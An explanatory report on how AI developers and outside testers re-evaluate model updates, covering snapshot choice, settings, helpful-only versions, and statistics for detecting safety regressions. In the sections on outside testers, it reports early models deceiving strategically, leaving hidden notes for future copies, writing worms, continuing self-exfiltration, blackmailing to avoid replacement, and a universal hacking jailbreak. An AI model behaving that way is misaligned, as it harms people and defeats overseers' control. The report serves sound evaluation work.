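Updates often combine several of these changes. The developer should then run the tests from every row that applies, and carry a result over only if all of those rows allow it. If it is unclear what the training included, the safest choice is to treat the update as broad training in reasoning, even if its announced purpose was only a friendlier tone.

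## Choosing which snapshot and settings to test

After deciding which tests to repeat, a developer has to choose which copy of the weights to test. Ideally it would test the weights it will release, but training often continues until shortly before release, and some tests take weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that METR spent three weeks testing the model for dangerous autonomy. A developer that runs such a test has to either delay release by three weeks to test the finished weights or start earlier on weights that it may never release.

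The settings also matter, because the same weights can score very differently depending on how long the model reasons, how many attempts it gets and whether it refuses the task.

### Testing while training continues

The simplest solution is to stop training, test the final weights and release exactly those, so that every result describes the released model. The drawback is delay, especially when the tests reveal a fault. Suppose a developer finds one on the last day of a three-week round of tests. Fixing it means more training and therefore new weights, so the developer must either test for another three weeks or rely on results from the faulty version. To avoid that choice, the developer may be tempted to leave a minor fault unfixed.

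For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic instead tested throughout training, generally running every dangerous-capability test on several snapshots of each model and on the final release candidates. Some snapshots did better on tests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and others did better on tests of hacking or working autonomously. Anthropic put all the scores in the report its leaders used to choose safeguards, so a high score on an early snapshot still counted.

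Using the highest score from several snapshots is a cautious way to measure capability, partly because noise raises the highest score. If five snapshots all have a true score of 50, and chance moves each result by about 2 points (one standard deviation), the highest of the five will average about 52.3. For dangerous skills, overestimating is the safer error. But the developer has to run five rounds of tests instead of one, and still has to test the final weights, which may be better than any earlier snapshot. Outsiders also see little of the benefit, because Anthropic's system card mostly gives results for the final model.

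Reporting the worst snapshot makes less sense for behaviour. Early snapshots of Opus 4 were often incoherent, and some readily helped to plan terrorist attacks when a system prompt told them to. Those results were useful to the people training the model, but they describe a model that the public never used. Behaviour can also change until training ends. Anthropic found that once Opus 4 believed it had started copying itself off the company's servers, it generally carried on. Anthropic trained against this very late, and only a test run afterwards could show that the behaviour largely remained in the final model.

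A developer can save work by running the slow tests on a snapshot and then using fast tests to compare it with the final weights. A similar comparison can let the developer keep using an old human trial. This approach would miss a late gain in any skill that the fast tests don't measure. OpenAI published no such comparison for its August hacking tests.

Testers can make such a recheck more useful by stating how much the model could improve before their conclusion might no longer hold. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, to seriously mislead them about its abilities, or to copy itself and survive on its own. It added that these conclusions would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5. METR estimated that o3 could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a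 person an hour and a half, and that GPT-5 could do the same on tasks that take two and a quarter hours. A developer that knows this margin can keep training for a few weeks and use fast tests to check that the model is still within it. For most interim updates, this seems better than a long freeze.

### What outside testers receive

Outside organisations are especially likely to test the wrong weights, because they depend on the developer for access and often need weeks to do their work. As early as December 2024, OpenAI's system card for its o1 model reported that outside red-teamers, experts who attack a model to find its faults, had tested a near-final snapshot, while other tests used the released model.

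Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Most of Apollo's tests looked for sabotage and deception, using a system prompt that told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". The snapshot deceived strategically more often than any other leading model Apollo had studied. It forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms. Apollo thought the model wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but advised Anthropic not to release the snapshot, even to its own employees.

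Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It attributed most of the problem to the snapshot's tendency to obey harmful system prompts, and it changed the training several times to correct this. One change restored a dataset it had accidentally left out. Anthropic believes the changes largely solved the problem.

However, Anthropic has no results from Apollo's tests on the final Opus 4. It bases its view that the released model behaves roughly like its other models only on its own tests, including an automated audit with similar scenarios. Its explanation is plausible, since Apollo's prompts were exactly the kind that the snapshot obeyed too readily. But Apollo's outside tests had found a serious problem, and rerunning them was the most direct way to show that it was gone.

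The mismatch was much smaller when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.1 in a scenario where the model can avoid replacement only by blackmailing someone. Anthropic used models from late in training that were "extremely similar, but not identical" to the released ones. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed no significant difference, and both attempted blackmail at worryingly high rates. Anthropic doesn't quantify the similarity, for example by stating how much training came afterwards. That matters little here, because the result is unflattering and Anthropic doesn't use it to argue that the model is safe. A low rate of blackmail would have needed stronger evidence that the tested models matched the released ones.

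By 2026, some outside testers were getting versions much closer to the release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, describes what several of them received:

- SecureBio tested two pre-release snapshots from 2 to 9 April. Both differed slightly from the released model, and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released version and report any differences "as needed".
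- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received a snapshot representative of the launch model and another that refused less often.
- The UK's AI Security Institute received the same two kinds of snapshot for its hacking tests, and also tested the safeguards against misuse.
- Apollo Research tested a snapshot representative of the final model, and compared it with an earlier one.

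SecureBio's plan to rerun the evaluations after release is good, because it would show whether "differ slightly" was a fair description, which readers otherwise have to take on trust. However, it can't protect people who use the model before the rerun.

The British institute's experience shows that safeguards can be out of date too. After six hours of work, its experts found a single jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the version it provided for checking was wrongly configured, so the institute couldn't verify the final setup. OpenAI says the final setup blocked every confirmed severe hacking jailbreak from other outside testers. This is reassuring about those attacks, but it doesn't show whether the institute's jailbreak, or a variation on it, still worked.

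### A version that does not refuse

Developers test for dangerous capabilities on a "helpful-only" version of the model, made without the training that teaches it to refuse. They do this because if a model refuses a long task, such as designing a piece of DNA, nobody knows how good its design would have been. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers on its multiple-choice biology test, but that doesn't work for long tasks.

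SecureBio's tests of GPT-5 show how much results depend on which version is tested. According to OpenAI, the standard model refused every prompt in SecureBio's long written tasks and agent tasks. Testing only that model would not have shown how well GPT-5 could do them. The helpful-only version scored 0.975 on designing DNA fragments, and 0.579 when the fragments also had to get past screening. It scored 0.15 on programming a laboratory robot, compared with 0.22 for people.

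A developer has to rebuild the helpful-only version for every update, because it has its own weights. If an update makes a model better at biology, the old helpful-only version hasn't had the new training, so testing it again would measure the previous model. The developer needs to train the refusals out of the updated weights or start from a snapshot from before the refusal training. Either method takes time and produces another set of weights that differs from the release. For GPT-5, SecureBio tested a standard version dated 13 July and a helpful-only version dated 26 July, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August.

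The helpful-only version may also be less capable. SecureBio ran both versions on five sets of biology questions that the standard model rarely or never refused, so the two can be compared fairly.

| Test | Standard GPT-5, 13 July | Helpful-only GPT-5, 26 July |
|---|---|---|
| Virology, with images | 41.4% | 37.7% |
| Virology, text only | 46.0% | 40.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 42.9% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 48.2% |
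| World Class Biology | 47.6% | 46.6% |

On the pathogen questions, the helpful-only version scored about a fifth lower than the standard model. o3 showed a similar drop, from 58.3% in its standard version to 46.0% in its helpful-only version. Training away refusals may damage other abilities, as any further training can, although the two versions might also differ in other ways. A developer should therefore run both versions wherever the standard one answers, and use the higher score. On tasks that the standard version always refuses, developers can't compare the two, and the helpful-only score may be too low by an unknown amount.

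CAISI used a practical compromise to test GPT-5.5's hacking skills. Its experts used the launch version and switched to the version with fewer refusals only when the launch version refused. For biology, CAISI compared GPT-5.5 with the helpful-only version of GPT-5 and found no broad increase in dangerous capability. That comparison was possible only because a helpful-only version of the older model still existed. Developers have good reason to keep such versions, but also to guard them closely, because they would be unusually useful to anyone who stole them.

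### How hard the model tries

For its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran behaviour tests at the lowest available reasoning effort, which reflects how most people use ChatGPT. It ran capability tests at the highest, which gives an idea of the most a determined user could get out of the model.

The low setting also tends to be the harder test for refusals. Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 99.06% of harmful requests with extra reasoning and 98.45% without it, and Anthropic found a similar difference for Opus 4. But more reasoning can make other behaviour worse. Grok 4.1, for example, was slightly more dishonest when it reasoned first. Paying ChatGPT users can choose a higher effort, so OpenAI's behaviour results don't cover every setting they use. Running a short set of behaviour tests at the highest setting would improve that coverage with little extra work.

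The "highest" setting for a capability test is hard to define. The UK institute allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a short hacking task, and 100 million for an attack on a simulated network. OpenAI reports that scores were still rising at those limits. The results show what the model could do within those budgets, and someone using more tokens might get further.

The number of attempts matters for the same reason. ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product from July 2025, failed all 16 attempts at one simulated network attack before its release. When OpenAI gave it 30 attempts for the GPT-5 card, it succeeded once. If its true success rate is 1 in 30, it would still fail 16 times in a row about 58% of the time, since (29/30)¹⁶ ≈ 0.58. A developer that gives an update more attempts than its predecessor may mistake the effect of the extra attempts for a new ability.

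OpenAI noted that verbosity, the setting that controls how long a model's answers are, can change test results. It ran GPT-5's dangerous-capability tests at a higher verbosity than outside software developers could select at the time, which suits a search for the model's limits. To compare an update with its predecessor, however, the model's developer has to keep the verbosity, the number of attempts and the other settings the same.

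### The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and a slower, much more expensive version, GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers the first. In the 2026 LessWrong post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), Parv Mahajan and a co-author objected that OpenAI had released Pro, probably the best model in the world for some dangerous tasks, without publishing any safety tests for it. They had noticed a similar gap with GPT-5.2 Pro after accidentally spending $6,000 to run it on a biology benchmark, where it did much better than they expected.

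A reader then pointed out that Pro was probably not a separate model. It seemed to use the weights of GPT-5.4 Thinking, with software around them that produces several lines of reasoning and selects the best. The post added a prominent correction and acknowledged that others had raised the issue as far back as o3-pro. For that version, OpenAI had referred people to the o3 system card because the underlying model was the same.

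OpenAI had explained in the GPT-5 card that it regarded results for the ordinary thinking model as "strong proxies" for Pro, so it didn't repeat its safety tests on Pro. A commenter on *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* defended this reasoning more fully, arguing that anyone can put a question to the ordinary model many times and have a model choose the best answer. If OpenAI has found the ordinary model safe to release, the commenter argued, it should already have allowed for people doing that, so selling the same thing as a product adds little risk.

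This argument is good if the original assessment considered repeated, parallel use, but weaker if OpenAI tested the model only one answer at a time. Outsiders can't reproduce Pro exactly because OpenAI doesn't show them the model's full reasoning, and a system that can see that reasoning may choose better answers.

The critics replied that people use the whole system, so testers should measure the whole system. OpenAI charges far more for Pro and lists it separately for software developers, which suggests that it considers Pro meaningfully better. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had asked only that OpenAI say so if it thought a full assessment of o3-pro wasn't worth the time. Mahajan and his co-author thought GPT-5.4 Pro was highly unlikely to cause a catastrophe, mainly because of safeguards such as the classifiers that OpenAI runs outside the model, but they complained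 that nobody outside OpenAI could check.

OpenAI had already accepted part of their case when it ran its biology tests on GPT-5 Pro, because GPT-5 was close to the High level in biology and parallel reasoning can raise scores. By March 2026, it was treating GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in both biology and hacking, so in those fields only a jump to Critical would have changed GPT-5.4 Pro's rating. That may be a sound reason for skipping the tests, but readers needed some test score for GPT-5.4 Pro to judge how far it was from Critical.

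The best evidence came seven weeks later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. OpenAI again called the ordinary model's results strong proxies for the Pro setting's, but it also tested GPT-5.5 Pro separately where it thought the setting could matter. On a test of biochemistry, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. The Pro setting added 6.94 points, about five times the 1.35 points gained from the new model. On the 60-question test of laboratory know-how, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80% when OpenAI left refusals out. Pro scored 81.67%, or 49 correct answers, one more than it needed to match the baseline.

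Neither result changed a rating. OpenAI had said beforehand that it would investigate a jump of 30 points on the biochemistry test, and it already treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology. But the results show that a setting can matter more than an update, and can push a model past a threshold that the ordinary version stays below. The critics therefore have the stronger argument on capability. A developer can test the strongest setting it sells and reasonably assume that weaker settings of the same weights are no more dangerous. If it tests only a weaker setting, the results must fall far enough below the danger level to allow for the difference between the settings. If the developer lacks the time to test the stronger setting fully, it can run the few tests on which the ordinary version came closest to a danger level.

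### Checking which version is in use

Even if a developer tests the right weights at sensible settings, an outsider may not know whether the deployed model uses those weights. A dated identifier, which is a model name that includes a snapshot's date, helps because the developer promises not to change the weights behind it. SecureBio's results for GPT-5 include an older model with this type of name, "OpenAI o3-helpful-only-2025-04-03". If testers record such a name beside every result, readers can tell whether two results concern the same weights.

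An undated model name can refer to different weights over time. OpenAI warns in its system cards that scores for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models, so they may differ from the scores at launch. An old model's scores in a new system card may therefore come from weights that didn't exist when the model's original card was published. A dated name avoids this confusion, but outsiders still have to trust the developer not to change the weights behind it.

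Outsiders can also look for changes themselves. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, but with the same weights, prompt and settings, each possible answer should keep turning up at about the same rate. An outsider can ask a short question many times, such as a request to name an animal, and repeat the exercise a month later. If an answer's share is *p*₁ in *n*₁ attempts and later *p*₂ in *n*₂ attempts, and *p* is its share in all the attempts together, the size of the change relative to chance is

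*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

Suppose the model names a fox in 300 of 1,000 attempts in the first month and 360 of 1,000 in the second (invented figures). Then *z* is about 2.85, and if nothing had changed, a difference at least that large in either direction would happen by chance only about four times in 1,000. But an outsider who tries 20 questions has roughly an 8% chance of seeing at least one such difference by luck. A safer approach is to require stronger evidence for each question, or to collect more answers to the one that looks suspicious. If the shares stayed the same with 2,000 attempts in each month, *z* would be about 4, and the difference would be very unlikely to be due to luck.

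A new system prompt, different routing or a software fault could also cause a clear difference, so a difference doesn't prove that the weights have changed. Using the developer interface helps, because the outsider controls more of the prompt and settings there than in a chat app. The weights may also have changed even if the test finds no difference, because an update could change how a model handles a conversation about self-harm without changing its choice of animals. The questions should include some on the behaviour that the outsider cares about.

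The method also needs a record of answers from the version that the developer tested. Outside testers with early access are well placed to make one. They could save several thousand answers from their snapshot and put the same questions to the public model on release day. The comparison would take hours instead of weeks, and a large difference between the two sets of answers would be a good reason to repeat the slower tests.

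## Measuring whether the new version is worse

The old and new versions will almost never get identical scores, even when a developer has tested the right weights at the right settings. Part of the gap is due to chance, because a model's answers are partly random and the score depends on which prompts were chosen. A model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next, and a different set of prompts would have produced a different score. The developer has to work out how large a gap chance alone could cause, and whether the results rule out a decline large enough to matter.

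### The standard error of a difference

Suppose a version answers *n* prompts and a grader marks each answer safe or unsafe. If the failure rate is *p*, the standard error is the typical distance that chance moves the measured rate from the true one:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

When the developer tests two versions on separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference between them is

SE(difference) = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

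Suppose the old version fails 50 of 1,000 prompts and the new one fails 70 of 1,000. The new version's measured failure rate is 2 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 1.06 points. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives *z* = 1.88. If the versions were equally safe, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 6% of the time, so the *p*-value is 0.06. By convention, a difference is "statistically significant" if its *p*-value is below 0.05, so this one falls slightly short.

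The 95% confidence interval is more informative. It extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference, which here gives a range from 0.1 points better to 4.1 points worse. If testers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) bases these formulas on the idea that the questions in a test are a random sample from a much larger, unseen set. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from its accuracy on all questions like them. The second has a wider interval because it includes the uncertainty from which questions happened to be selected. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on the first measure and not on the second. For a safety test,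 the second is usually the right measure, since users will enter prompts that the developer didn't test.

### Giving both versions the same prompts

A developer can get much more out of the same 1,000 prompts by giving them to both versions and comparing the answers prompt by prompt. Suppose the totals are the same as before, 50 failures and 70, and the individual results are these:

| | New version safe | New version unsafe |
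|---|---|---|
| Old version safe | 920 | 30 |
| Old version unsafe | 10 | 40 |

The 960 prompts on which the versions agree contribute nothing to the difference, which comes entirely from the other 40. If *b* prompts got worse and *c* got better, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

SE(paired) = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

With *b* = 30 and *c* = 10, the standard error falls from 1.06 points to 0.63, *z* rises from 1.88 to 3.18, and the *p*-value drops from 0.06 to about 0.0015. Without extra testing, a result that a developer might have dismissed as noise becomes strong evidence of a regression.

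Pairing helps whenever two models tend to find the same prompts hard. Miller expects this even of unrelated models, and an update has far more in common with its predecessor than two unrelated models do. Outsiders usually can't do the calculation, because it needs the result for each prompt. Miller recommends that developers publish the paired differences with their standard errors, or at least the correlation *r* between the two models' scores. With *r*, anyone can compute

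SE(paired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* · SE₁ · SE₂)

Asking each question several times also reduces noise, but each extra answer helps less. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, getting two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Four answers reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because repetition doesn't remove the variance that comes from which questions are in the test. In another example, with 198 questions, getting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

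Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature (the setting that controls how randomly it picks words) to remove the randomness, because this changes the behaviour being measured and can even increase the noise. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK and the US, also warns that answers still vary at temperature zero, for instance because of how the provider's computers group requests together.

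### Answers that are not independent

All these formulas assume that results are independent, but often they aren't. A test may contain ten questions about one passage, or the same request in many languages, and a model that fails one tends to fail the others. When Miller allowed for this on a reading test called DROP, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, which is equivalent to having about a ninth as many questions.

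Long simulated conversations have the same problem. In its August tests on mental health and self-harm, OpenAI scored the share of the model's messages that complied with its policies. A model that has started to go along with a distressed user in its fifth message will probably still be doing so in its sixth. If each conversation has *m* messages and the correlation between messages in the same conversation is *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 20 messages and a correlation of 0.3 (both invented), that factor is 6.7, so the true standard error is 2.6 times the naive one. Testers who count every message as independent will see significant changes that aren't there. They can avoid this by treating the conversation as the unit and calculating how much scores vary between conversations.

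### What the ± has to mean

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% (± 0.29%) of harmful requests and Opus 4 to 97.27% (± 0.43%), a difference of 1.49 points. Testing whether this difference is statistically significant requires knowing what the ± stands for, and the table's caption doesn't define it. It could be one standard error or half the width of a 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors).

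| If the ± is | Standard error of the difference | *z* | *p*-value | Answers per model implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard error | 0.52 points | 2.9 | 0.004 | About 1,450 |
| Half of a 95% interval | 0.26 points | 5.6 | Below 0.0000001 | About 5,600 |

The last column comes from solving the standard error formula for *n*. The second reading is somewhat more likely, because charts elsewhere in the same document have 95% intervals, according to their captions. The refusal rates for harmless requests don't show which reading is right, because they don't fit the simple formula on either one. Opus 4's rate with extra reasoning was 0.01% (± 0.07%). If that was one refusal in 10,000 answers, the standard error would be 0.01 points and half the interval would be 0.02, rather than 0.07. Anthropic may have weighted the prompts or used another formula.

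The conclusion holds even on the pessimistic reading, and even if the effective sample is smaller than it looks. The size of the ± for each mode suggests that half of the answers came from the model with extra reasoning and half without. If both modes got the same prompts, and the two answers to each prompt always agreed, the effective sample would be half as large. The standard error would then be 0.73 points and *z* about 2.0, which is still just significant. The true *z* is probably much higher, since this calculation ignores any gain from pairing. Opus 4.1 was almost certainly better at this test than Opus 4, but readers shouldn't have to do these calculations to find out.

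### Three runs out of ten, then six

Long tests of dangerous capabilities can't produce thousands of results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones", its 32-step simulated network attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer snapshot of the same model, which AISI received later, succeeded in 6 of 10.

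The success rate doubled, but with ten runs each the normal approximation behind *z* isn't reliable. Fisher's exact test instead counts the ways the 9 successes could have fallen among the 20 runs. If the two snapshots had the same success rate, all C(20, 9) = 167,960 arrangements would be equally likely. The older snapshot has *k* of the successes in C(10, *k*) × C(10, 9 − *k*) of these arrangements, which is 25,200 for *k* = 3. Adding the more lopsided cases of *k* = 2, 1 and 0 gives 31,060, or 18.5% of the total. Splits that favour the older snapshot by at least as much are equally likely, so *p* is about 0.37.

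This result is weak evidence of a difference and even weaker evidence that there was none. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, two sets of ten runs would give a significant result only about 12% of the time. AISI would need at least 40 runs of each snapshot to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The same caution applies to the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on this range. Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, and AISI reports 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, which makes *p* about 0.18. Using the 2 of 10 that OpenAI's July card reports for GPT-5.5, *p* would still be 0.07.

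Other results make it much more likely that the newer Mythos snapshot was stronger. It solved AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had solved it before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found the April version much stronger than the early one, which was close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave the April version to its partner companies, so people who compared GPT-5.5 with "Mythos Preview" could reach opposite conclusions depending on which snapshot they had in mind. AISI concluded that later iterations of one model can meaningfully change estimates of what frontier models can do. That is a fair reading of the combined evidence, though the two sets of ten runs wouldn't support it alone.

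When tests are this expensive, testers can learn more from each run by recording more than success or failure. For example, the older snapshot completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Comparing the average number of steps completed, along with the spread between runs, would also use the information from failed attempts.

### Why "no significant difference" is weak reassurance

OpenAI wrote that the August GPT-5.6 Sol "performs comparably (i.e., no statistically significant difference)" to its predecessor in most categories of forbidden content, and used similar wording for image prompts and the new tests for teenagers. Anthropic also found "no significant difference" in blackmail between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The phrase means only that the testers couldn't rule out that the versions were equal, though readers may think they ruled out a serious difference.

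Suppose a developer gives each version 200 prompts, and the old one fails 5% and the new one 8%. The difference is 3 points with a standard error of 2.5, so it is far from statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 points better to 7.8 points worse, so the new version could still fail more than twice as often as the old one.

This way of testing also rewards developers for using fewer prompts, because a smaller sample widens the interval and makes a statistically significant difference harder to find. With 20 prompts, almost any update would be "comparable". In a very large test, however, a difference too small to matter can be highly significant.

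### The non-inferiority test

In a non-inferiority test, the developer instead starts by assuming that the new version is unacceptably worse, and has to collect enough evidence to reject that assumption. Medical researchers have long used these tests to show that a cheaper or gentler drug isn't much worse than an established one.

The developer first fixes a margin, Δ, the smallest loss that it would regard as unacceptable. Let *d* be the true loss, meaning the new version's failure rate minus the old one's, and *D* the measured loss. The starting assumption is *d* ≥ Δ. The developer calculates

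*z* = (Δ − *D*)/SE

and rejects the assumption if *z* is above 1.645. An update that is worse by exactly the margin then has only a 5% chance of passing. Put another way, the developer computes an upper limit on the loss, *D* + 1.645 × SE, and the new version passes if the limit is below Δ. The test uses 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only a loss counts against the new version.

Significance and non-inferiority answer different questions, and all four combinations of answers can occur. The figures in this table are invented.

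| Failures, old and new | Prompts | Upper limit on the loss | Significantly worse? | Passes with a one-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 8% | 200 for each version | 7.0 points | No | No |
| 5% and 7% | 1,000, the same for both | 3.0 points | Yes | No |
| 5.0% and 5.1% | 10,000 for each version | 0.6 points | No | Yes |
| 5.0% and 5.2% | 100,000 for each version | 0.4 points | Yes | Yes |

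Under the usual wording, a developer would call the first and third updates "comparable", although the evidence for the third is much stronger. The developer would call the fourth a regression, although the loss is almost certainly below half a point.

In published figures, for example, Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% (± 0.09%) of harmless requests, and Opus 4 refused 0.05% (± 0.07%). If each ± is a standard error, the upper limit on the increase is 0.03 + 1.645 × 0.11, or about 0.2 percentage points. That is below even a margin of 0.25 points, so it would support Anthropic's description of the two versions as comparable, though these ± values don't fit the simple formula.

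The UK institute's ten runs can't do the same for a dangerous capability, where the worry is a rise in the success rate. The measured rise was 30 points and its upper limit is roughly 65, so the result couldn't meet any useful margin. That is a reason to assume the newer snapshot is more dangerous until someone shows otherwise.

Careless measurement can make the test easier to pass. Suppose an automated grader misses 20% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. A true loss of 1 point will then appear as a loss of 0.78 points (1 − 0.20 − 0.02), however many prompts the developer uses. The International Network recommends checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. The developer can use the error rates from this check to correct the measured loss or tighten the margin.

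### How many prompts it takes

If the two versions are truly equal, with failure rate *p*, the number of separate prompts needed for each is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/Δ²

The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an equally safe update has an 80% chance of passing. With a safe-response rate of 95% and a margin of one percentage point, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.095/0.0001, or about 5,900 prompts per version, and four times as many if the margin is halved.

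Pairing, which means giving both versions the same prompts, cuts it considerably. The share of prompts on which their results differ then replaces 2*p*(1 − *p*) in the formula. The last column below assumes this share is 4%, as in the earlier example of 1,000 prompts.

| Margin | Separate prompts, per version | The same prompts for both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 23,500 | 9,900 |
| 1 point | 5,900 | 2,500 |
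| 2 points | 1,500 | 620 |
| 3 points | 650 | 275 |

These numbers assume that the update causes no true loss. If the update is really half a point worse and the margin is one point, the developer has to distinguish a loss of 0.5 from a loss of 1, which takes about 24,600 separate prompts per version for the same chance of passing. A developer that considers a half-point loss acceptable can't easily avoid collecting the extra data, because it needs that data to show that the loss is only half a point.

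A developer can run a few thousand prompts when requests are short and grading is automated, but not when experts have to grade conversations or when each attack uses 100 million tokens. In those cases, the developer should report the upper limit it could establish on how much worse the new version might be, instead of claiming that the versions are equal.

Existing guidance covers only part of this. The International Network recommends repeating trials, calculating beforehand how many test items are needed, and publishing intervals. But its guidance is mainly about capability tests. It excludes tests of how models tend to behave, including automated refusal tests, and does not cover interpreting results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft practices in January 2026 that include a section on analysing and reporting results, but these are also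 for automated benchmarks. Miller's sample-size formula calculates how many questions are needed to detect a difference, which is about 969 for a 3-point difference in his example. Developers can use his treatment of pairing and clusters for non-inferiority, but they have to set the margin themselves.

### Forty measures at once

A system card for an update may compare dozens of measures. If a developer runs 40 independent tests at the 5% level on two equally safe versions, there will be two false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Some false alarms will look like improvements, but the chance of at least one apparent regression is still 64%.

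The traditional Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 40 tests has to reach *p* = 0.00125. This controls false alarms but makes real regressions harder to detect, and a developer would need about twice as many prompts to keep the same statistical power. It also gives developers an incentive to add irrelevant measures, because each one would make every regression less likely to reach significance.

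For safety, it is better to use the uncorrected results as a first screen, then retest with fresh prompts any measure that looks worse. If the two versions are equally safe, each false alarm has a 5% chance of recurring, so the chance that any of the 40 measures is significant twice is about 10%. Making the second test larger than the first makes it less likely that a real regression will miss significance the second time and be dismissed.

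The significant decline on self-harm that OpenAI found in August was one result among many comparisons, so it could have been a false alarm. But the measure is one of the most important, and running more simulated conversations was an obvious way to check. OpenAI's reassuring result from live traffic is another finding of no difference, so its value depends on how large an increase the experiment could have missed.

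If an update has to pass a non-inferiority test on every measure, no correction for false reassurance is needed, because an update that is worse by the margin on even one measure has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But good updates will also fail. With 80% power on each of 40 independent tests, an equally safe update would pass all of them about once in 7,500 attempts. For it to have an 80% chance of passing them all, each test needs more than 99% power, which for a one-point margin takes about 16,600 separate prompts per version instead of 5,900.

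Measures overlap in practice, so the true numbers are less extreme. A developer would still do well to choose in advance a few measures that an update must pass, and to use the others as screens for possible problems.

### Failures too rare to count

When a model never fails a test, the standard error formula gives zero, which wrongly implies that the failure rate is known exactly. It is better to calculate the highest failure rate *p* that would still produce no failures in *n* trials 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A model with no failures in 300 trials could therefore still have a failure rate of about 1%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

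Comparing two versions takes even more prompts. Detecting a rise from one failure in 1,000 to two in 1,000, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 23,500 prompts for each version. Detecting a rise from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 takes about 235,000. OpenAI has enough live traffic for samples of that size, but the grader's errors then limit the measurement. If the grader wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 and the true failure rate is one in 10,000, there will be ten false flags for every real failure, and people will have to check the flagged answers.

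Developers can also use prompts chosen to be hard, as OpenAI does for its content tests. Detecting a change takes far fewer prompts when a model fails 5% of the time than when it fails 0.01% of the time. But the result applies only to hard prompts, so the developer has to assume that a model that does worse on them also does worse in ordinary use, and vice versa.

A fixed margin in percentage points makes little sense for rare failures. With enough questions, the rise in Grok 4.6's dishonesty rate from 0.67% to 1.90% would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of three percentage points, although the rate nearly tripled. For such measures, the developer should set the margin as a ratio, for example by requiring the new version to fail less than 1.5 times as often as the old one.

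### Who should set the margin

A developer can use statistics to determine whether a loss is below one point, but whether a one-point loss is acceptable depends on what a failure does to people and how many people encounter it. If, hypothetically, a million conversations a week resemble the test prompts, a one-point loss means 10,000 more bad answers every week. Some people might accept that many more needlessly gory stories in exchange for a more useful model, but hardly anyone would accept that many more answers encouraging self-harm.

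The team that wants to release the update is badly placed to choose the margin, because it knows the schedule and, once it has seen the results, which margin would let the update pass. The margin should be based on the potential harm, and the number of prompts should then be based on the margin. A common mistake is to start from the budget, find that it covers 650 prompts, and choose a three-point margin because that is what 650 prompts can support.

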